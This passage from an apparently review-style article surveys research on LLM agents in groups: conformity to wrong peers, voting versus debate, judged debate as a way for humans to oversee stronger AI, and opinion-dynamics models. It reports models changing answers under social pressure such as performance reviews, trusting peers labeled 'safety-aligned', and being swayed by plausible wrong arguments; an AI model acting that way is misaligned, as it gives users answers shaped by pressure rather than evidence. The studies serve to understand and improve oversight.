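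The first five methods lowered receptivity on all three tests, and their results fell close to a single line on which more resistance meant less receptivity. Devil's Advocate hardly helped, and its small gain in resistance on MMLU could be due to chance. Hussain and Nielbo explain that the trade-off arises because a model that cannot check the answer cannot tell a wrong peer from a right one. An instruction can make the model trust its peers less without helping it identify which ones to distrust.

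Whether Reflection helps overall depends on the peers. On MMLU, it raises accuracy only if right models face unanimous wrong peers almost twice as often as wrong models face unanimous right ones. Suppose a model and its four peers are each right 70% of the time on two-option questions, with independent errors. The model is wrong while all four peers are right on 7.2% of the questions, and right while all four are wrong on only 0.6%, so Reflection would do much more harm than good. Even if the peers are four copies of another model, each case occurs on 21% of the questions, and Reflection still lowers accuracy. It helps when a manipulator controls the peers, or when they share a misconception that the model does not.

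### Working the problem out first

Reasoning can avoid the trade-off because it gives the model evidence that does not come from its peers. A correct derivation contradicts peers who are wrong and supports peers who are right. Hussain and Nielbo tested this explanation by dividing the MMLU subjects into 20 whose answers a model can derive, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that mainly require recall.

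| Questions | Change in resistance | Change in receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, derivable | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| MMLU, recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |
| GPQA | +4.7 | −10.0 |
| SimpleQA | +5.9 | −7.3 |

Only the derivable subjects showed a clear gain in both. Reasoning cannot supply a fact the model lacks, so it did not help with recall. Many GPQA answers can be derived, but these models averaged 36.9% on the test and probably could not derive most of them correctly. A wrong derivation gives a model a bad reason to reject its peers' correct answers.

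Hussain and Nielbo classified the subjects as derivable or recall after seeing the differences between the three tests, which could have biased their classification. A rater who knew only the written criterion agreed with them on 56 of the 57 subjects, but the result still needs confirmation on new questions.

It is also unclear whether reasoning makes models better at judging their peers, because Hussain and Nielbo did not test models that reasoned without seeing any peers. Some final answers may have improved only because reasoning let models solve problems on their own that they got wrong when they had to answer at once.

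### Who the peers are

Labels can change how much a model relies on its peers even when they carry no information about accuracy. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. With unlabeled peers, the models conformed 13.3% of the time. Other versions of the experiment told each model which group it belonged to and labeled the peers as members of the same group or a different one.

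| Groups | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |

An arbitrary color is unrelated to who is right, so the difference between 16.4% and 4.2% is a clear case of influence without evidence. By contrast, a model could have reasons to treat humans or other model families differently.

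Adding one peer who gave the right answer did not reliably reduce models' conformity. In Asch's experiments, one such ally reduced people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In Soffer and colleagues' study of models, an ally from the same group as the wrong majority made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally came from the other group, conformity rose to 21.4%. Hussain and Nielbo's models saw no group labels and conformed less when one peer gave the right answer, so the labels may explain why the two studies' results differ.

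Claimed credentials had a larger effect than group membership. Models conformed to peers who were wrong 19.6% of the time when those peers were labeled "safety-aligned" and 6.2% of the time when they were labeled as not safety-aligned, although being safe is different from being accurate. Anyone who can write these labels can change how much influence a peer has, regardless of what the peer knows.

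Reasoning before answering reduced conformity to unlabeled peers from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group membership. But all the majorities in the study were wrong, so the results do not show whether reasoning also made the models reject correct answers from peers. Soffer and colleagues recommend collecting each model's own judgment before showing it any others.

### Pressure to fit in

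People sometimes go along with a group because they want its approval, which psychologists call *normative* conformity. In *informational* conformity, they instead treat other people's opinions as evidence. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested six models for normative conformity with questions that have no right answer, such as whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. They gave the model a private preference for one fruit, told it that other participants preferred the other fruit, and asked for its vote.

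Four of the six models sided with the others more often when the prompt described a named ballot instead of a secret one. Five did so more often when the prompt said the vote would count in a performance review than when it said the vote would not. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but conformed much more when the vote affected its review. Four models also conformed more when they expected to work with the same people again. None of these changes gave the models any new information about the fruit.

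Bito and colleagues also gave the models an invented record of earlier meetings in which others had backed a particular speaker. Four of the six models became more likely to vote with that speaker, even though the earlier meetings had concerned unrelated matters, such as the color of a wall.

The models had nothing to lose by giving up their preferred fruit, which the prompt had assigned to them. They may also have been playing the employee role that the prompt set up. These experiments therefore show that social pressure can change a model's vote, but not that it would make a model abandon a factual answer it had good reason to believe. Testing that would require repeating the ballots and performance reviews with questions that have right answers and peers who are sometimes right.

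## Does debate add information or only agreement?

The peers in most conformity experiments follow a script, so they cannot explain their answers or change their minds. Models in a debate can do both, so they may find mistakes that a vote would leave in place, but they also have more chances to copy one another. Comparing the debate's result with a vote on the models' answers from before the debate helps separate the two effects.

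### Why debate can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved that under certain assumptions debate does not, on average, change how likely the agents are to be right. In their model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total count, which is also the probability that it gives that answer. After each round, it adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

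Suppose each of five agents starts with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, which is a 60% belief in the right answer. On average, three of their five answers are right. Adding all five answers to each agent's counts gives the right answer 9 out of 15, which is still 60%. If all five answers were right, the belief would rise to 73%, and if none were, it would fall to 40%, but these changes average out.

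In general, suppose an agent has a total count of S and believes the right answer with probability p. It sees n answers from agents whose average belief in the right answer is q. Its expected belief after the round is

(Sp + nq) / (S + n).

If q equals p, the agent's expected next belief is p, which makes its belief a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. The agent's expected belief rises if its peers are more accurate than it is and falls if they are less accurate. When all agents have the same total count and hear everyone, these gains and losses cancel, so the group's average belief does not change.

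The result concerns individual agents' beliefs, and a vote can become less accurate even when those beliefs do not. In the example, a majority vote before the debate is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, all five agents hold the same new belief because they all added the same five answers, and a vote on their next answers is right 67.5% of the time. Each agent is as accurate as before, but the chance results of the first round now affect all five in the same way, so their mistakes cancel less often.

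Choi and colleagues' rule for updating beliefs is Bayesian only in a narrow sense, because it estimates how often the group gives each answer, not which answer is true. An agent that knew its peers were independent and right 60% of the time would learn more from a four-to-one split. On a two-option question, the odds would favor the majority's answer by 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1. Agents that reasoned this way would all adopt that answer, which would make each of them more accurate without changing the group's majority answer.

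### Voting before and after a debate

Choi and colleagues compared debates among five copies of a model with a vote on the copies' initial answers. Their seven tests covered arithmetic, grade-school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and choosing the better chatbot reply.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
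| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Debate beat a single agent in most of these comparisons, but a vote without debate did better. Much of the gap between Qwen's vote and debate results came from 100 arithmetic problems, on which the vote was right 99% of the time. Accuracy on these problems was 76% after two rounds of debate and 67% after three, compared with 81% for a single agent. Debate seems to have harmed accuracy there, which the martingale result alone would not predict. On the other six tests, Qwen's debate and vote were nearly tied, at 73.4% and 73.2%.

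Longer discussions did not help in *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) either. Three agents discussed multi-step reasoning questions for one to ten rounds before voting. Accuracy fell slightly as the number of rounds grew, although it jumped at the tenth. Adding agents raised accuracy slightly.

Choi and colleagues also tried to make debate favor correct answers. In one version, agents that agreed with the majority kept their answers. In another, each agent adopted the majority's answer with 30% probability. With Qwen and two rounds, both versions raised average accuracy from 73% to 76%, but neither beat the plain vote.

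A third version used the answer key to stop agents from changing an answer once it was right. After five rounds, its average accuracy was 83%. Choi and colleagues present this as an upper bound on what a bias toward right answers could achieve, but lucky guesses also raise the figure. On a question with four options, an agent that guessed at random up to six times and stopped at the first right answer would end up right 82% of the time.

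### Confidence that tracks accuracy

The martingale result assumes that right and wrong answers influence agents equally. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that expected belief in the right answer rises if agents give more weight to confident peers and if confident answers are more often right.

In the example with five agents, suppose three answer correctly and are more confident than the two that answer incorrectly. Each right answer then adds 2 to its count, and each wrong answer adds 1. The count for the right answer goes from 6 to 12 and the count for the wrong answer from 4 to 6, so belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 67%. If the agents that were wrong were the confident ones, belief in the right answer would fall to 53%.

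Models do not reliably have this kind of confidence. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, studied panels of three GPT-5.5 Chat agents that judged whether a text supported a claim. When an agent's stated confidence was at least 0.9, it was right only about 58% of the time, less often than when its confidence was between 0.6 and 0.7 (63%). Debate hardly fixed this. Confidence in the second round correlated much more strongly with confidence in the first (0.69) than with being right (0.10).

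Zhu and colleagues therefore trained two small models to state their confidence accurately and to use their peers' confidence when revising their answers. They also tested a diverse start, which draws ten initial answers and keeps the five that differ most. The table gives average accuracy over six tests.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
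| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Diverse start, trained without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Diverse start, trained with confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

The models were trained on questions from four of the six tests, so training could explain part of the gain over the vote. The last two rows give a fairer comparison because both versions had extra training. In those rows, confidence added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama.

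### Criticism that finds errors

An agent that reads its peers' arguments can confirm one argument and find a wrong step in another, as well as count their answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds this private criticism to Choi and colleagues' model as an extra set of counts.

Suppose the agent that starts with 6 counts for the right answer and 4 against hears three right answers out of five, which brings it to 9 of 15, and criticism then adds 5 more counts. If the agent's criticism only repeats its existing belief, 3 of those counts go to the right answer, and the agent stays at 60%. If it can tell good arguments from bad ones well enough to put 4 there, its belief rises to 13/20, or 65%. The same one-count advantage would add only 3.3 percentage points in the next round and 2.5 in the one after, because each round's counts are a smaller share of a growing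 total. The agents also read increasingly similar material, so their errors become more correlated and a vote gains less from combining their answers. Liu and colleagues expect debate to help early, then to help less or even do harm.

Researchers trained models to criticize better by showing them pairs of their own conflicting solutions to mathematics problems and rewarding correct final answers. They then compared one round of debate among five agents with a vote on the same agents' first answers. The table shows how many points debate added on average over four mathematics tests.

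| | Ordinary training | Training on conflicting solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.1 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.6 | +4.9 |

Training also improved the models' first answers, so the table shows gains over a stronger vote. Two of the four tests have only 30 problems each, and a model can check its answers on all four by working through the steps. Criticism may help less where models must recall a fact, as Hussain and Nielbo found when they asked models to reason before responding to peers.

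### When one right answer is enough

The most optimistic theory of peer debate comes from Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. In their model, each question has a hidden "concept", roughly the right way to understand it. Agents infer the concept from the question and from one another's responses, and then answer. Hu and colleagues argue that debate beats a vote on the initial answers under these conditions:

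- The true concept makes a right answer more likely than any false concept does.
- The question itself fits the true concept best.
- No agent rules out any concept from the start.
- Once the concept is fixed, the agents' responses are independent.
- At least one initial response fits the true concept better than any false one.

Debate can beat a vote in this model because each response is weighted by how strongly it supports a concept. Suppose one agent gives a derivation that makes the true concept 20 times as likely relative to a false one, while four others give vague wrong answers that each make the false concept twice as likely. The odds are 20 to 16 in favor of the true concept, although a vote would go four to one against it.

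Debate can lead to the wrong answer even when most responses are right. Suppose the odds start even, three right responses each multiply the odds of the right answer by 2, and two persuasive wrong ones each divide them by 4. The odds of the right answer fall to 1 to 2. The independence condition is also hard to meet after the first round. Agents that have read the same arguments may repeat them, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying or shared bias can violate the condition.

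In their experiments, debate beat the vote for all four models on LLMBar, a test of judging which reply better follows an instruction, by 1.0 to 4.1 points. But on a set of reasoning problems from BIG-Bench, debate scored below the vote, by 4.4 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 7.8 with Llama 3.1 8B.

Zhu and colleagues start the debate from a diverse set of answers, which raised the share of questions with at least one right initial answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. However, choosing for variety discards information about how often each answer came up. If seven of ten answers are right and the other three are wrong answers that all differ, the most varied set of five contains only two right answers, so the share of right answers falls from 70% to 40%.

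Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that Choi and colleagues and Hu and colleagues are each right about a different situation. In their view, debate is neutral when the agents are alike and corrects errors when one agent has a right answer that the others can recognize. In their system, a leading model answers alone and consults a peer only if the probabilities of the words in its answer suggest that it is unsure.

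Their guaranteed gain in accuracy is the product of how often the leader is unsure, how often a consulted peer then has a right answer, and how much that answer helps. If these are 30%, 50% and 20 percentage points, accuracy rises by at least 3 points. The guarantee assumes that the leader loses nothing on average when the peers it consults are wrong. This is doubtful, because a single wrong peer often overturned a right answer in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment.

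### What changes without any peers

Models often change an answer just because someone asks again, so a change during a debate does not prove that the peers caused it. In a *no-peer control*, researchers ask a model to reconsider without showing it any peer responses. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* to measure how much of a debate's effect comes from the exchange.

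Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, and at least two copies disagreed on 1,048 of them. Hao and colleagues had complete records for 1,040 of these, which gave them 5,200 cases of one copy answering one disputed question. In each case, the copy answered again in three separate trials, each starting from its first answer. In one trial it reconsidered alone, in another it saw the other copies' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasons.

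Agents changed 37.0% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasons. The first trial was the control, and its rate suggests that peers did not cause all of the changes in the other two.

Hao and colleagues then looked at the 3,277 answers that agents had kept when reconsidering alone. After seeing their peers' answers, the agents switched to one of those answers in 960 cases (29.3%). Of these switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

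Even the 29.3% may include changes that would have happened without peers. An agent that changes its answer by chance a third of the time will often keep it in one solitary trial and change it in the next, and on a disputed question the new answer may well match a peer's. Repeated solitary trials would directly measure how often agents change their answers by chance. Hao and colleagues found that three identical requests for a first answer on GPQA, even at temperature zero, produced different answers in 22.4% of comparisons.

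The wording of the control prompt also affects how often a model changes its answers. When shown its earlier answers to GPQA questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of them after being neutrally asked to answer again and 16.7% after being explicitly asked to reconsider. The rate also varies widely between models. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers on its own, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%.

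Peers did make individual agents more accurate, but the group's answer gained nothing over solitary reconsideration.

| Second answer | One agent, disputed questions | Majority vote, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.88% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone | 42.17% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 44.48% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Seeing answers and reasons | 45.87% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

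Compared with having agents reconsider alone, full debate made the majority right on 107 more questions and wrong on 107 others, so the majority's overall accuracy was the same. Debate also used 57% more tokens, the units of text that models process. Individual answers can improve without improving the group's answer, because an agent that joins a majority that is already right doesn't change the result of the vote.

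Whether peers helped depended heavily on whether they had the right answer. Among agents that started with a wrong answer and kept it when alone, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11.3% faced a majority that was right. Hao and colleagues also compared cases with equal support for the agent's first answer. In these cases, agents adopted a right answer from their peers 33% of the time and abandoned a right answer for a wrong one 24% of the time, so peers' answers carried some useful information.

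In a further experiment, Hao and colleagues controlled which of an agent's four peers gave the right answer. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% when none of them was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. Having one correct peer helped, as Hu and colleagues' theory predicts, but the agent still rarely answered correctly when the other three were wrong.

Hao and colleagues also tried to prevent harmful changes. They predicted which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and told the top fifth to judge independently. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 points in this group, but helpful ones fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

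These results come from copies of one model, a single round of exchange and multiple-choice questions. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) found a similar pattern with pairs of different models that exchanged feedback once. In 19 of 21 settings, the models were more accurate after debate than when they answered once, but in only 9 were both debaters more accurate than a model that reflected on its own answer.

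### Agreement in words and in answers

Agents that say they agree may not have changed their minds. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions that have no right answer. Before each reply, Qian told the model to be friendly and seek common ground, to be neutral, or to be hostile and test the other's position.

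The instruction strongly affected what the models said. Across groups, they reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet they kept the same answer from the beginning of a debate to the end in 92% to 97% of cases, so someone who read only the transcripts could wrongly take politeness as a sign that the debate had succeeded.

Hao and colleagues' agents changed their answers much more often than the models in Qian's experiment, but Hao's questions had right answers, and the agents already disagreed on them. Models may have less reason to revise a political opinion. Qian's groups also included newer models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, so these two studies alone are not enough to explain the difference.

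Agreeable models can also cause a decision rule to fail. When Kaesberg and colleagues let agents approve as many answers as they liked, the agents often approved all of them, and 59% of the discussions ended without a decision.

Ji tested whether the second round of a debate contained anything new. The three agents played a skeptic, an advocate and a subject expert, but they were copies of one model and read the same evidence. Ji converted their arguments into numerical representations of meaning and measured how far each second-round argument was from the first-round material. The median distance was 0.068, so a typical second-round argument closely resembled something already said.

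A close paraphrase can still correct a crucial detail, so low novelty does not prove that the second round was useless. On WiCE, a test of whether Wikipedia's sources support its claims, agents were right 83.6% of the time when they could read the earlier discussion and 78.8% when they could not. But on 49 of 120 test items, the panel was wrong with every version of the role instructions that Ji tried. Discussion could draw these agents' attention to evidence they had overlooked, but it could not supply evidence that none of them had.

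### Leaving the decision to a judge

In judged debate, the debaters do not have to agree, and each wins only if it persuades the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

An audit illustrates why this might be true. Two debaters dispute the total of 1,024 invoices, and the judge has time to read only one invoice. The honest debater asks the liar for the totals of the first 512 and the last 512. If the overall total is false, at least one of these must be false too. The honest debater picks a false one, and the liar has to defend it by splitting it the same way. After ten splits, the dispute is about a single invoice, which the judge can read.

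Irving and colleagues used a similar idea to prove that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle far harder problems than it could by checking one adviser's proof. They also tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits, using an image classifier as a judge that saw only six pixels of each picture. The judge was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% of the time when two debaters chose them.

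The argument for debate fails if the honest debater cannot find the false step. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described *obfuscated arguments*, long arguments containing a mistake that neither side can locate. In the audit, the honest debater would know that the total is wrong but not which half to challenge. The judge must also evaluate the last step correctly, and disputes about history or policy rarely reduce to something as simple as one invoice.

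Two studies from 2024 tested the idea with language models. Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Weaker models judging these debates were right 76% of the time, and human judges 88%. With neither a debate nor the story, the model judges were right 48% of the time and the human judges 60%. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model rated most persuasive. This made the judges more accurate, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the debater arguing for the correct answer more than it helped the opponent.

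Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks. According to Qian's summary, debate beat direct answering when the debaters could see an article that the judge could not, but results were mixed on other tasks. More turns of debate brought no significant benefit. When only the debaters have read the article, their quotations give the judge new information. When the judge has the same evidence, debate can help only by improving how the judge interprets it, and a misleading argument can make that interpretation worse.

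The 2025 study of cultural questions added a judge to its pairs of debating models. The judge's final answers beat solitary reflection in 20 of 21 settings, while both debaters did in only 9. But the judge was a larger model than the debaters, so its own knowledge may explain some of the advantage. A fair comparison would include the same judge answering without the debate.

### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

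A judge that cannot check an argument may respond to how convincing it looks. Hao and colleagues measured this influence by presenting models with a right answer as their own earlier choice, then showing them a wrong answer from one peer. They kept the wrong answer fixed and varied only its presentation. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer.

| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
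|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is right | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that does not solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Of the four presentations, plausible wrong reasoning swayed all three models the most. General text that resembled reasoning swayed GPT-4o but made DeepSeek more resistant, so length alone does not affect all models in the same way. Hao and colleagues did not match the presentations for length, so some of the effect of wrong reasoning could also come from its length.

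The percentages overstate the danger in ordinary debates, because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. The models also received arguments for only one side. A judged debate adds an opponent whose task is to expose the flaw, and this experiment doesn't measure how much that would help. It does suggest that the opponent's task may be hard, because a judge may find a plausible wrong argument more convincing than an answer with no argument.

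The order of speakers can also matter. Ji ran every debate in all six possible orders and found that the first speaker tended to pull the panel toward the verdict its role favored. On SciFact, a test of scientific claims, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending on the order, with the same evidence. On the other five tests, accuracy varied by 1.6 to 4.0 points. A fixed voting rule produced these verdicts, so the order affected the agents' own conclusions rather than a separate judge's reading of the transcript. Ji notes that individual model judges can also favor an answer for its position or length.

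One way to limit such effects is to ask for arguments that a judge can check. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) uses a judged debate about errors in a model's response, in which debaters are told that the judge will favor decisive tests and verified quotations and penalize repetition and unsupported claims. These rules bring the debate closer to the audit, where the judge can settle the dispute by reading one invoice. But the judge must still be able to tell whether a test is decisive and whether a genuine quotation supports the claim.

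## Why does one agent sway a group more than another?

When agents discuss a question over several rounds, some starting opinions count more than others. In models of human discussion, this happens because of the weight agents give to one another and to themselves, and that weight may have little to do with their evidence.

### Influence from repeated averaging

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of how a group reaches agreement. Each agent gives fixed weights, adding up to 1, to its own opinion and its neighbors' opinions. In every round, each agent replaces its opinion with the weighted average. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues explain in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* that this leads to agreement when every agent can affect every other, directly or through intermediaries, and at least one gives some weight to its own opinion.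 All the agents then approach a single weighted average of their starting opinions, and an agent's weight in that average is its influence.

Suppose A gives itself a weight of 0.8 and gives B and C 0.1 each, while B and C weight all three agents equally. An agent's influence comes from the agents that listen to it, itself included, in proportion to their own influence. If A has influence x and B and C each have y, then

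x = 0.8x + (1/3)y + (1/3)y.

So x is 10/3 times y, and because x + 2y = 1, A has 62.5% of the influence and B and C have 18.75% each. The table shows how A's influence depends on the weight it gives itself, if it splits the rest evenly. The last column assumes that A starts at 0.70 and the others at 0.30, as in the example of the copied model.

| A's weight on itself | A's influence | Final opinion |
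|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 33.3% | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 40.0% | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 62.5% | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 87.0% | 0.65 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.70 |

An agent that never changes its belief has all the influence, even if the others give it very little weight. A smaller weight only makes them take longer to adopt that belief.

This calculation does not use evidence. The agents also keep the same weights in every round, even though their neighbors' later opinions partly repeat earlier ones. DeMarzo and colleagues call this failure to adjust for repetition persuasion bias.

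### When averaging makes a crowd wise

In 2010, the economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson worked out when such simple averaging leads a large group to the truth. They assumed that the agents' starting estimates have independent errors and are right on average. Under these assumptions, the group's final opinion approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks toward zero.

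This condition fails if everyone gives one agent a fixed share of their attention. Suppose each follower gives a leader a weight of 0.1 and spreads the rest evenly over the followers, while the leader gives half its weight to itself and half to the followers. The leader's influence x satisfies x = 0.5x + 0.1(1 − x), so it is one sixth regardless of the number of followers. If the leader's initial estimate is off by 60 and the followers' estimates are accurate, the group's final opinion will be off by about 10.

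Unequal influence also wastes information in small groups. If all the starting estimates are equally reliable, the number of independent estimates the final opinion is worth equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared influences. For A, B and C, with influences of 62.5%, 18.75% and 18.75%, that number is 2.17, compared with 3 if their influence were equal.

Golub and Jackson's condition does not protect against an error that all the agents share. For example, copies of one model can have equal influence and still agree on that model's mistake.

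### Two experiments on human crowds

Experiments on people have had mixed results on whether seeing others' estimates helps. In the study by Lorenz and colleagues, people's estimates converged, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, which made the range a worse guide for an outsider.

In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola put people in networks of 40, showed each person the average of their neighbors' estimates and let them revise their own. When everyone had the same number of neighbors, the group's average became more accurate. When everyone was connected to one central person, the group's average moved toward that person's estimate, and its error was more likely to grow.

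The group's average improved because people with more accurate estimates revised them less. In DeGroot's model, averaging among agents with equal influence brings their estimates together but leaves the group's average unchanged, so equal connections alone can't explain the improvement.

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people estimate 100, 130 and 160, for an average of 130. If the accurate person uses A's weights from the earlier example and the others use B's and C's, the group settles on 117. If the person who said 160 uses A's weights instead, the group settles on 143. The person using A's weights is equally stubborn in both cases, but this helps the group only when that person is accurate.

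The groups in Lorenz and colleagues' study had no central member either, so network shape does not explain why the two studies differ. However, Lorenz and colleagues had only twelve groups, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement.

### Attachment to a first view

Real groups often stop short of full agreement. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended DeGroot's model to allow for this. In their version, each agent also keeps some attachment to its first view. In its simplest form,

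next opinion = g × first view + (1 − g) × weighted average of current opinions.

When g is 0, this is DeGroot's model, and when g is 1, the agent never moves. Suppose A never moves from 0.70, while B and C start at 0.30 and have a g of 0.5. B and C then settle at 0.40, and A's first view has half of the influence on the group's average. If B and C had a g of 0, they would settle at 0.70, and A's first view would have all of the influence.

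Attachment to first views can also limit errors in communication. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) compared the opinions that models put into messages with those that readers took from them. Every model distorted opinions somewhat, and Llama-4-Scout, for example, shifted them downward. In groups without attachment, distortions that leaned one way built up until the agents confidently agreed on the wrong value. If each exchange lowers opinions by 2 percentage points, 20 rounds of pure averaging lower them by 40 points. With a g of 0.2, the drop never exceeds 8 points.

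### The shape of the network

A stubborn agent's influence also depends on its position in the network. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) uses the Friedkin–Johnsen model to prove that a completely stubborn agent has the most influence at the hub of a star, through which all messages pass, less in a network where everyone talks to everyone, and the least as an outer member of a star. The table applies the paper's formulas to agents that place 20% of their long-run weight on their first view and 80% on their neighbors, whom they weight equally.

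| Position of the stubborn agent | Influence among 10 agents | Influence among 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 82% | 80% |
| Member of a fully connected network | 38% | 5% |
| Edge of a star | 25% | 3% |

Adding agents dilutes a stubborn member's influence unless that member is the hub. A developer whose system sends every message through one coordinating agent therefore gets little protection from a larger group if that agent is stubborn.

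A good hub can still serve a group well. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) had seven agents judge 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined. A formula combined each agent's answer with its neighbors' answers, weighted by confidence. A GPT-4o hub was right 69% of the time when the formula ignored the hub's own answer and 77% when it ignored the other agents' answers. The hub was most accurate, at 82%, under the paper's "self-reliant" setting, which still gave its own answer only a third of the weight if all seven agents were equally confident.

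Without a hub, groups with more connections agreed faster. With the self-reliant setting, GPT-4o agents that each had two neighbors agreed in 5.1 rounds on average and were right 79% of the time. When all the agents were connected to one another, they took 3.4 rounds and were right 85% of the time. Han and colleagues warn that dense networks also make it easier for a group to become confident in a wrong answer, so failures can be worse even when average accuracy is higher. Because their formula set the updates, these results also provide little evidence of how much weight the models would have given one another on their own.

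### Groups that drift toward the model's own opinion

Yazici and colleagues tested whether language models follow DeGroot's model when they write their own replies. Groups of 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed topics such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds, with prompts that assigned each agent a starting position and usually told it how much weight to give its own opinion. The agents' disagreement shrank about as fast as DeGroot's model predicted, but they did not converge on the predicted opinion. The model correctly predicted whether agents would end up for, against or neutral only 32% of the time, no better than guessing.

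The groups seemed to move toward opinions that Gemini already favored. Some groups that began mostly in favor of bitcoin turned against it, while those that began against it tended to stay against it. On veganism, the groups moved toward being in favor.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, measured this pull by adding the same fixed lean for every agent to the Friedkin–Johnsen model. They fitted it to discussions of climate change, vaccines and gun control among groups of 30 agents running on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Adding the lean cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. Accounting for agents' attachment to their first views hardly improved the predictions, even though the prompts kept reminding agents of their assigned positions.

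If agents have a lean but no attachment to their first views, they all end up at the lean, so no agent's starting opinion has a lasting influence. For Llama 3.1 on gun control, the fitted weights were 0.038 for the first view and 0.289 for the lean, which implies that the starting opinions determined only about 12% of the final average. In a case like this, a long discussion among copies mostly shows what the model would have said anyway. Probine and colleagues caution that the lean may also include effects of the prompts and of how they measured opinions.

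Other studies found a better fit for the classical models. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), five identical agents with different starting positions followed DeGroot's model almost perfectly, although the fit was weakest for Mistral Large. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, the Friedkin–Johnsen model fit well for groups of five agents discussing multiple-choice questions. That study let the agents' stubbornness and the weights they gave each other vary by question, which makes a close fit easier. The topics may matter too, since a model may have a strong lean on vaccines but none on an unfamiliar exam question.

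### Influence when no answer is correct

Models are unlikely to share a preference for a particular answer in a naming game, because the names are meaningless. *Who Is the Influencer?* mixed large, medium and small models from the same family in groups of 24. Each agent's memory held the last 20 labels it had heard, and started with only its own model's label, such as "fmhja". In each step, one agent chose a label and another added it to its memory. The prompt did not mention agreement as a goal.

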